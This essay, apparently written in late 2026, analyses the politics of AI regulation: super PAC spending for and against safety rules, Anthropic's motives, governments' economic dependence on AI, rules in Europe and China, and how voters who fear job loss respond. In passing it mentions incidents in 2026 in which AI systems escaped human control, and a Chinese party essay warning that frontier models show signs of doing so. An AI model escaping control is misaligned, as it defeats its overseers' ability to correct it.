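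The table is also weak evidence. AI super PACs spent about $8 million on the losing side of these races, a tenth of their total spending, and Leading the Future was involved in only two of them. It chose to stay out of most close contests, so there was no real test of whether its money could win them.

Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy to try to show that voters punished support for AI itself. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were "boosters", but this supports the claim only if boosters were a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats. AI was also a minor issue for most voters. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found in the first half of 2026 that AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

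Research on campaigns also suggests that money will have little effect in November. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on how people voted in general elections. Campaigns persuaded more people in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose. If that holds for AI money, New York's 12th District, where the heavier spender lost, was a fairer test than South Carolina.

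A defender of the strategy could answer that its purpose was to influence legislators through the threat of spending, never to win close races. Zingales' Mafia boss rarely carries out his threats, and a super PAC with $20 million in the bank may influence legislators even if they never see it spend any. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes advice to Democrats that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing" about AI. Election results cannot show how many took that advice, and there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

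Politicians' public actions suggest that the fear was weak by the autumn. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election, and he won. In Utah, Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and won his state Senate contest in June. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. If legislators had feared the network, it would not have needed to spend money on re-electing a supporter of such a bill.

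Some donors gave up too. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. An adviser to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving it money, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These people had good information and no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, though they may have wanted to distance themselves from an unpopular group.

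On balance, Leading the Future failed at its main aim, which was to make opposing regulation the safe position for politicians. The evidence is less clear on whether AI money can ever do that. Hashim and Irwin mostly attribute the failure to a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems escaped control, after which voters "overwhelmingly" wanted regulation. The network might have done better in a year with fewer such incidents.

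### Why AI fortunes also fund regulation

The simplest version of the resistance prediction is that nobody who is rich because of AI would donate to support rules that restrict it. Three explanations fit the donations to Public First and its allies, and each probably applies to some donors.

Sincere concern about safety is the most straightforward explanation for these donations. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety, years before there was a bill to support or much money to protect. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe would suffer from one themselves, however many shares they own. But the donations are weak evidence of sincerity because they cost these donors so little. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.06% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

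Political risk is a more serious drawback for Anthropic. Trump has called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public positions could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A company that cared only about its profits for the next few years would probably have said less in public.

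A company may also support a rule because it hurts rivals more. The best evidence comes from the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

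Most of that effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, reports a harsher result from a study of about 4 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps left the market after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Neither study shows that Google wanted the law, and large technology companies lobbied hard against parts of it, but a rule can help a company that opposed it.

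The comparison fits frontier AI laws only loosely. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, so small firms bear legal costs that large ones can easily afford. SB 1047 and SB 53 applied only to the developers of the most expensive models. A start-up below the threshold would have paid nothing, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had to comply. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its large rivals if it already did what the law required and they did not. It might also gain if customers trusted a regulated product more.

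The third source is staff who disagree with their employers. Brockman's network spent $8 million against Bores, but OpenAI's biggest employee donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). The same article found that staff and executives at Anthropic gave to the same side. Public First Action's leader has said that its donors also include Google DeepMind employees.

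OpenAI's employees affected election spending through protest as well as through their own donations. By early October it had become public that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after employees protested. That was more than the network's remaining cash, nearly as much as it had spent on elections until then, and far more than the employees could easily have raised to oppose it. Transformer, the news site where Hashim and Irwin write, had published reports that helped provoke the protests, so its account is not detached. Frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and an executive who angers them risks losing people who are very hard to replace.

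These employees are among the people who have gained the most from AI. A political movement of ordinary workers would have needed millions of members to match their donations. Because the gains were concentrated, a few thousand people had enough money to influence politics and enough bargaining power to stop their own company's president.

Anthropic's founders could soon spend far more than the total spent in 2026. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the pledged shares were worth about $112 billion at the 20 November price. Just 0.1% of that would be more than AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. However, the pledge does not commit any money to politics. American charities may not take part in election campaigns, so the founders would have to fund campaigns through a group such as Public First Action.

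### Whether Anthropic wants rules that suit Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic think it supports regulation so that it can control the rules. Lansing points out that the company at first opposed SB 1047, then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own federal bill to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing thinks this shows that Anthropic doesn't want regulation "taken out of its own hands".

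Anthropic replies that the rules it wants would bind Anthropic. In its prospectus, it tells investors that such rules "would apply to us" and could raise its costs, delay its models or slow its growth. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the statement is more credible than a press release. But it is limited evidence, because companies list even remote risks there, and the passage gives no estimate of the costs.

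Anthropic's positions on actual bills are a better guide, and they partly support each side. The critics are right that Anthropic asked for major cuts to SB 1047. But Lansing leaves out that it came around to the amended bill, which three of the largest AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, still opposed. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* cites that opposition to rebut the claim that the bill was a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulator. Among the other developers, only Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill.

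SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic. Opposing the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was riskier, because the ban would have freed Anthropic from state rules and the White House wanted preemption. The draft federal bill would go further than the California and New York laws by letting the government stop a model's release, a power both states had dropped. But the government could use this power only if there were an imminent risk of mass death. Officials would rarely be able to prove such a risk before a model was in use, so the power might go unused for years.

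Anthropic has therefore backed stronger rules than its main competitors would accept, while usually trying to narrow the penalties and officials' discretion. This is poor evidence of regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, because none of these bills exempted Anthropic or kept out small rivals. It fits a company that wants binding rules close to its own practice. Supporters of regulation gain a rich ally, but its support has limits. A bill to pause frontier model development, or to let a regulator block a release on suspicion, would test Anthropic's motives much better than anything legislators have voted on so far.

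### What the split does to the resistance prediction

The elections support only part of the resistance prediction. Larger AI fortunes did bring much more money into politics. But the prediction also assumes that people with large stakes in AI will mostly spend against safety rules, and by June more than half of the AI money in federal races had gone toward supporting such rules.

The contest model, in which only the largest stake on each side matters, is consistent with AI money on both sides. Anthropic and a few hundred wealthy employees supply the large stake that supporters of regulation lacked. The model also implies that the industry will spend more in response, as long as it remains the stronger side. Kovacevich thinks this happened, and told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state safety laws.

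Supporters of regulation now depend on very few people. Brockman's decision shows that one donor can quickly weaken a network, and the same could happen to Public First. Anthropic now has outside shareholders who may dislike its political spending, but they cannot easily stop it because the founders control just over half of the votes. That control also means nobody could easily stop the founders from changing their minds about the spending.

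Competition between two groups of AI donors may also narrow the range of rules that politicians consider. Candidates could expect help from one group if they wanted transparency rules and state safety laws, but less if they wanted something that no AI company supports. El-Sayed, who called for a ban on superintelligence, won in Michigan although an AI group spent money against him.

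## Governments that depend on AI for growth

A government that needs AI investment may avoid safety rules even if no company lobbies against them. Political scientists call the influence that companies get from this need *structural power*. It could help explain why AI companies spend so little on politics compared with what they have at stake. Its effect is easy to exaggerate, because a government that dislikes regulation for other reasons will also avoid safety rules.

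### How dependence differs from lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic argument that a government in a market economy has to make investment attractive because it cannot order companies to invest. Companies decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to produce, but voters blame politicians for unemployment, which gives politicians a strong reason to keep business confident. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's remark that an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to do this.

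Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that when a reform makes investment less profitable, investors look for better returns elsewhere. Jobs are lost and growth slows, even if nobody intends to punish the reform. Politicians who expect these losses do not propose the reform.

Blokland illustrates the argument with Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a poor German state that expected 12,000 jobs from it. State leaders courted Elon Musk and began changing zoning plans, building roads and moving a railway station. But the project still had to undergo environmental tests and deal with residents' objections, and production began in March 2022 instead of July 2021 as planned. Dependence made the politicians eager to help, but they could not ignore existing laws.

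Governments also pass rules that businesses oppose, such as the American pollution laws of the 1970s. Lindblom accepted that companies do not always win, and in 1977 he thought they had been slowly losing influence for decades. His theory is therefore most useful for explaining why some companies have more structural power than others.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compare the two countries' 2008 bailouts in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). In October 2008 both governments wanted all their large banks to accept public money, including the healthy ones. Including healthy banks would make the scheme look less like a rescue, and the government would probably make a profit when they repaid the money. In Britain, HSBC refused. It earned most of its revenue abroad and could risk annoying the British government, which ended up owning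 large parts of the weakest banks. The US Treasury made the same demand of nine banks, and all accepted. Culpepper writes that no healthy American bank could credibly defy its regulators, because its future depended on the American market.

Banks in both countries had excellent lobbyists and easy access to ministers, so lobbying cannot easily explain why the healthy ones got their way only in Britain. The difference was how much the banks and the government needed each other. Woll (2016) compared a wider set of bank rescues and also found that differences in lobbying did not explain the results. The financial industry was most powerful when it collectively did nothing and left the government to solve the problem.

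These studies suggest how to tell the two kinds of power apart. If lobbying decides a dispute, the side with more spending and access should win. If dependence decides it, the side that can more easily do without the other should win, and governments should make concessions that nobody requested. On this test, American frontier developers look more like the American banks than like HSBC, because the United States is their most important market and controls exports of the chips they need. The government may depend on the AI industry as a whole, but it depends much less on any one developer. That may be why it could impose the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

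### How much the American economy depends on AI

The economist Jason Furman made the most careful estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), which used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. This seems far too small for one of the largest investment booms in American history, which now costs about $840 billion a year.

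Imports explain most of the gap. GDP counts what a country produces, so a $100 server from Taiwan adds $100 to investment and subtracts $100 as an import. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went abroad, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. Construction workers and suppliers then spend some of what they earn, but the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates, which reduce investment in housing and other buildings.

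Rising share prices add about as much again, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects raise GDP by about 0.6% and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would be half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would be an unpleasant slowdown, but far from a recession.

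Politicians more often hear much larger numbers. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's own earlier calculation. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) cites the bank ING's estimate that AI investment accounted for about a third of growth in 2026. The 2025 calculation removed technology spending from the total without removing the imports it paid for, and it didn't account for what would have replaced that spending. Furman's simulation is a better guide to what the country would lose. But structural power depends on what officials expect, and a president who believes that AI supplies a third of growth will act on that belief.

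Governments also have good reason to worry more than the model implies. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. The second flaw matters because companies increasingly borrow to build. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the five largest builders will spend over $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Leases, private loans and joint ventures fill the gap and make it hard to see who would lose if the tenants stopped paying. Projected investment for 2025–2032 totals $10.3 trillion, so many more lenders could soon have a stake in avoiding any rule that slows construction.

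The gains from using AI are a weaker source of dependence so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists, found only small effects on overall productivity and jobs.

### A test in the stock market

On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 4.36% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by 5.52%. Technology companies lost about $2 trillion in value, according to *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026). Investors expected Congress and the states to restrict AI and data centres. Voters in ten states had just decided on local measures, nearly all of which backed limits on data centres, according to *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Eight companies exposed to AI made up more than a third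 of the S&P 500, so their losses pulled down the whole market.

This is close to the automatic punishment that Lindblom described. It happened before any legislator had voted, but it did not stop the politicians whom investors feared. The next day, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) described plans for many bills on AI and data centres. A month later, after further falls and turmoil on Nvidia's board, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were still pursuing limits on AI.

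The test was easy, however, because share prices partly recovered the next morning and planning a bill requires little commitment. The fear also seems to have been mainly about data centres. A construction ban removes investment directly, whereas a testing requirement costs a developer very little compared with a new campus, unless it delays a product for months. Democrats in Congress may also worry less about a downturn than the president does, because voters usually blame the president for the economy. By late November the White House was among those asking what would happen if the boom ended, according to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026).

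Donald Trump's record fits Lindblom's theory better. In November 2025 he wrote that state rules threatened a "Major Growth Engine", Fox News reported. In May 2026 he called off a widely expected order to rein in AI. His administration saw the industry as a way to deliver the growth he had promised, according to Fortune (2026). In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most important developers, publicly warned of serious dangers, but Trump rejected calls for stronger safeguards and said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Lobbying by these two companies cannot explain his refusal, because they were asking for more caution. However, other companies and investors were still pressing for light rules, and Trump had promised deregulation before the boom grew so large.

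Trump's tariff policy is equally ambiguous. The Cato Institute found that AI hardware entered the United States almost tariff-free in 2025 because Trump had exempted it from his tariffs on most other imports. The companies had asked for the exemption, but a president worried about growth would have granted it anyway.

Unequal gains may weaken the AI industry's structural power over time. In Lindblom's account, politicians protect business because voters reward prosperity. But voters reward only the prosperity they notice, and a finished data centre employs far fewer people than a car factory, while most of the gains from shares go to the richest tenth of households. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Driving Trump's Economy Turns Into a Political Liability* (2025) described voters' doubts about the industry, which economists credited with driving growth. If growth from AI no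 longer wins votes, politicians have less reason to protect the industry.

### Taxes and government shareholdings

Governments also have a direct financial stake in AI, and California's is the largest. If Anthropic's staff eventually paid the state's top income tax rate of 13.3% on their nearly $250 billion of shares and options, California would receive about $33 billion, roughly a seventh of its annual general fund spending. The actual amount will be smaller because some staff live elsewhere and others will give shares away. California nevertheless passed the first American law on frontier AI, after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill.

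US federal revenue depends less on AI companies. A 2025 law also lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so the boom reduces their tax bills at first. Hopes for later revenue are high enough that economists have written a Brookings paper titled *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026). A government that counts on AI to stabilise its debt has another reason to keep the industry growing.

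Shareholdings and revenue-sharing deals create a more obvious conflict of interest. The federal government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. That December, Trump said the government would receive 25% of Nvidia's revenue from selling a type of advanced chip to China, so it would profit from exports it is supposed to restrict for security reasons. The amounts are small for now. If Nvidia sold $20 billion of these chips, the government's $5 billion share would be about 0.1% of federal revenue.

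### Competition with China

Trump's November 2025 post also argued that state rules would let China catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. This argument is separate from structural power, which in Lindblom's account works through politicians' fear that investors will stop spending. The race argument appeals to the fear that a rival country will gain a military or economic advantage. It can persuade people who have no interest in share prices, and companies can use it without mentioning their own profits.

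How much a safety rule would set back the United States in its AI race with China depends on the size of the American lead and the kind of rule. PolitiFact reports one estimate that Chinese companies match the best new American model within six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the gap at six months in January 2026. If the gap is six months and a law adds a month of tests before each release, the lead falls to five months and stays there, provided developers keep working during the tests. A law that halved the pace of American progress would eliminate a six-month lead in a year if China did not slow down. The argument that regulation would let China catch up is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against testing or incident reporting.

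American policy does not treat the race as an overriding concern either. In an interview described in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, Trump said that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot". Such a lead would leave room for some delay. His government has also let China buy better chips, although PolitiFact notes that this could narrow the gap. Export controls on chips would slow China without imposing any safety rule on American developers, so a government worried mainly about the race should be reluctant to loosen them.

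### Europe's rules and its own companies

The European Union (EU) has few frontier AI developers, but three of its member states tried to protect companies they hoped would reach the frontier. The AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties.

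France had Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced about $500 million of funding. The two governments were protecting growth they hoped for. Neither company was large enough for its departure to cause a downturn, so they lacked structural power in Lindblom's usual sense. Mistral had unusually good access to the French government, because Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised it and held shares, and France's public investment bank was also a shareholder.

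The three governments won only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but applied the heaviest ones to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, probably more than either start-up had used by then. Developers of such models must assess serious risks, secure the models and report incidents. In 2024 Aleph Alpha, the company for which Germany had risked a weaker law, largely stopped trying to build large general models.

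Pressure to relax the act grew as Europe fell further behind. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. The proposal is what one would expect from a government protecting its own economy, since it would mainly help European businesses that sell or use AI for these uses and would keep the main duties of general-purpose model developers, most of them American.

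Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine under California's law.

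### China and party control

Chinese officials spoke more strongly about AI safety in November 2026. The state's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, according to the news site ifeng. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are evidence of what the party wants officials to take seriously, but they are not laws. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but later left it out.

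Party control reduces the leverage that companies gain when the government depends on them for growth. Chinese companies cannot fund a rival party, and the state controls the largest banks and can approve or stop a share sale. In 2020 it halted what would have been a record share offering by the payments company Ant, then spent more than a year tightening rules on technology companies, even though investors lost more than $1 trillion. An American president would find it very hard to ignore such a loss for so long.

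The party still needs growth, however, for jobs, public support and its rivalry with the United States. The party softened its campaign as the economy weakened in 2022. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a repeated swing between lax and harsh regulation of Chinese technology companies. In 2023, officials likewise replaced a strict draft of the generative AI rules with a milder final version within three months. Dependence on AI for growth therefore affects Chinese rules through the leadership's own goals and much less through any company's threat to leave. If the leadership decides that AI threatens its control, it can act quickly, without waiting for voters or donors to agree.

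### Whether countries that gain less regulate more

If dependence alone determined regulation, the countries with the least to lose would have the strictest rules. The record does not show this.

| Government | Economic stake in AI | Leverage over frontier developers | Main rules by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Very high | Very high: home market and control of chip exports | No frontier safety law |
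| California | Very high, including income tax | High: home of most developers | Safety plans and incident reports |
| EU | Low in frontier models, higher in uses of AI | High when its members act together | Binding duties and large fines |
| China | High | Very high over Chinese companies, low over American ones | Binding rules, mostly on public services and content |
| South Korea | High, through memory chips | Limited | A general AI law with small fines |

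The EU and the American federal government fit the prediction, but California does not. South Korea fits only partly, because it has a general law but the maximum fine is about $20,000. Most countries that gain little from AI have no binding AI law, so they do not appear in the table. Many of them lack the staff to test a frontier model, and an American developer could stop selling there at almost no cost, which puts it in the same position as HSBC in Culpepper and Reinke's analysis.

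Europe has more leverage because its roughly 450 million people are a market that few companies would give up. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect", and it works best when a company cannot easily make a separate product for Europe. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities to comply with EU rules, the results apply wherever it releases that model. But the developer can also delay the model's release in Europe, as Meta did when it withheld some models in 2024, or ask the US government to threaten tariffs. Regulation therefore seems most feasible for governments that have a large market and few leading AI companies of their own, and very few governments meet both conditions.

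### If states stopped needing their citizens

A longer-term argument is that AI could free governments from depending on their own people. States have generally needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and that need has given ordinary people bargaining power. If AI did most of the work and supplied most of the revenue, a government could ignore public demands for safety rules and lose little.

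Research on oil is the main evidence. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI can replace workers, companies and states will have much less incentive to invest in people, just as some oil states neglect education and non-oil industries.

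*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without a coup or an AI rebellion. These systems serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human participation. As AI gradually replaces that participation, they have less reason to respond to people. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the state, and a state that depends on their taxes has less reason to resist.

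The argument requires AI to replace most human labour, which has not happened. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue, so the government still depends mainly on taxing what people earn. This dependence protects ordinary workers less than it might seem, because the richest 1% pay about 40% of the income tax.

Drago and Laine's argument also assumes that governments look after people mainly because they need their labor. Pensioners are a strong counterexample. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners inherited rights that workers won when the state needed their labor. But then voting rights can outlast the bargaining power that produced them, at least for a time.

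The analogy with oil rests on disputed evidence. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only from about 1980, after governments took control of the oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect depends on who receives the money. Private companies own most frontier AI, so the more immediate danger in the United States may be a government that depends on a few companies, which is Lindblom's problem on a larger scale.

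Norway, Canada and Australia have stayed democratic despite large resource revenues. All three had elected governments and working courts before most of the money arrived, and the United States and the EU already have both. This is the best reason to doubt that AI revenue would destroy democracy wherever it appeared, but it is only partly reassuring. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as workers, soldiers and police, and no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its people in any of these ways.

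Even a government that no longer needed its citizens would want some safety rules, because a ruler has good reason to fear AI that disobeys. It might test models for loss of control and punish companies that hid accidents. It would be most likely to drop the rules that limit its own use of AI.

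## Whether people who expect to lose from AI demand regulation

The backlash prediction assumes that people who lose from AI will push for rules on it. For that to happen, a worker has to suffer or expect a loss, blame AI or its makers, prefer safety rules to other remedies, and vote accordingly. Many people can drop out at each step. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the workers who fear for their jobs blame AI companies, half of those prefer safety rules to a tax or a payout, and one in ten of those votes on the issue. Then two or three of every 100 workers who fear for their jobs would vote for safety regulation. Researchers have some evidence on each step.

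### Fear has run ahead of the losses

American workers expect far more job loss from AI than economists have measured. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,000 workers conducted between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, they put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. Yet job advertisements and layoffs in the most exposed occupations showed no statistically significant change.

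The average combines a worried minority with a large group who feel safe. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%, compared with 40% of those who did. The average estimate was 18% for non-users and 25% for users. Ten more hours of AI use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do their own tasks. Fear of replacement may also lead people to practise with AI to protect themselves.

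In Western Europe, workers who are highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their earnings and job prospects, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper argues that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it.

### How people voted after earlier shocks

The best evidence on how people who lose economically vote comes from trade. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, competition from its factories destroyed many American manufacturing jobs, but some places lost far more than others. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) calculated how much Chinese competition each local labour market faced, based on the industries it already had. It counted only the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export, so that changes in American demand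 could not distort the result.

Between 2002 and 2016, a congressional district heavily exposed to trade (at the 75th percentile) became 13.2 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican, relative to a lightly exposed district (at the 25th). In a similar comparison of counties, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose about 0.9 points more in the heavily exposed county between 2000 and 2008. The effect on seats could be much larger than the effect on votes because Republicans gained in close districts. Both estimates are only marginally significant, meaning that if trade had no effect, chance alone would produce results this far from zero somewhat less than one time in ten.

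The same shock moved other counties to the left. Where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, heavier exposure made the election of a liberal Democrat 21.5 points more likely. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of county, so the economic losses created an opening for candidates who offered a sharper explanation of them.

Autor and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that representatives from districts more exposed to import competition cast more protectionist votes on trade bills, whichever party held the seat. They found that the effect was about twice as large in electorally competitive districts. This is the closest precedent for the predicted backlash against AI, because legislators acted against the apparent cause of their voters' losses.

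Industrial robots had a similar effect on voting in Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They estimated people's exposure from their age, gender and education and from the jobs that similar people in their region had held before the robots arrived. Current occupation would have been misleading, because a person may now drive a delivery van because robots took the car factory job they would otherwise have had. To rule out local causes, they predicted robot adoption in each country from the pace of adoption in other countries.

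*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021) found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot adoption were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. That is a large gap, since these parties averaged only about 5% support in the sample. The link held after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

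Left-wing parties gained no support from the adoption of robots, although workers at risk of automation tend to favour redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation because governments were short of money and the main parties' welfare policies had become similar. Automation had also weakened the unions that linked factory workers to the left. Nationalists promised broad protection, in some cases including a tax on companies that used robots.

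### Why technology escaped the blame

Many workers at risk from automation blamed foreigners instead. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2021) used a national survey from the 2016 American election and found that workers in jobs that were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and want limits on immigration, even after accounting for the usual explanations of those views. This is a correlation, and some of these workers may have faced foreign competition too. But Wu cites an estimate that higher productivity accounted for more than 85% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, and trade for 13%. Other economists attribute a larger share to trade.

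Wu offers several reasons why people put little blame on machines. Politicians can easily blame foreigners and promise a tariff or a border wall, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for a more efficient factory. People also like what technology does for them. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing technology would be bad. And many workers believe that an employer who refuses new machines will go out of business.

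Most of these reasons apply less well to AI. A few companies build the best models, their founders are famous and extremely rich, and a ban on new data centres is as easy to explain as a tariff. Wu wrote in 2021 that no prominent politician had presented automation as a conflict between "us" and "them". By 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt data-centre construction until the country had strong safeguards for workers, consumers and communities (Common Dreams, *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*). People are therefore more likely to blame AI companies than they were to blame robot makers, although they could still blame trade or immigration instead.

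### Experiments on job fears and policy

Surveys alone cannot show whether fear of AI causes people to want a policy, so researchers have tried to induce that fear experimentally. They warn a randomly chosen group about automation, then compare its views with those of a group that was not warned.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang found little effect in three such experiments, published in 2019. Participants who learned about automation did not support policies to prepare workers for it any more than before, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that they also kept their views on trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs.

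Later results were mixed. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a research column reposted on Naked Capitalism, described an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than retrain. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation and jobs, which reduced their concern. The findings shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand, so the average effect can be close to zero even when many people change their minds.

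Zhang later ran an experiment with Anil Menon on AI itself (UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). They told some of 2,440 American adults that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 and take many jobs, and told the rest nothing. Taken together, the warnings raised concern about unemployment but did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable (UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). The experiment ran in March 2024 (ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*), so an early date might seem more plausible now.

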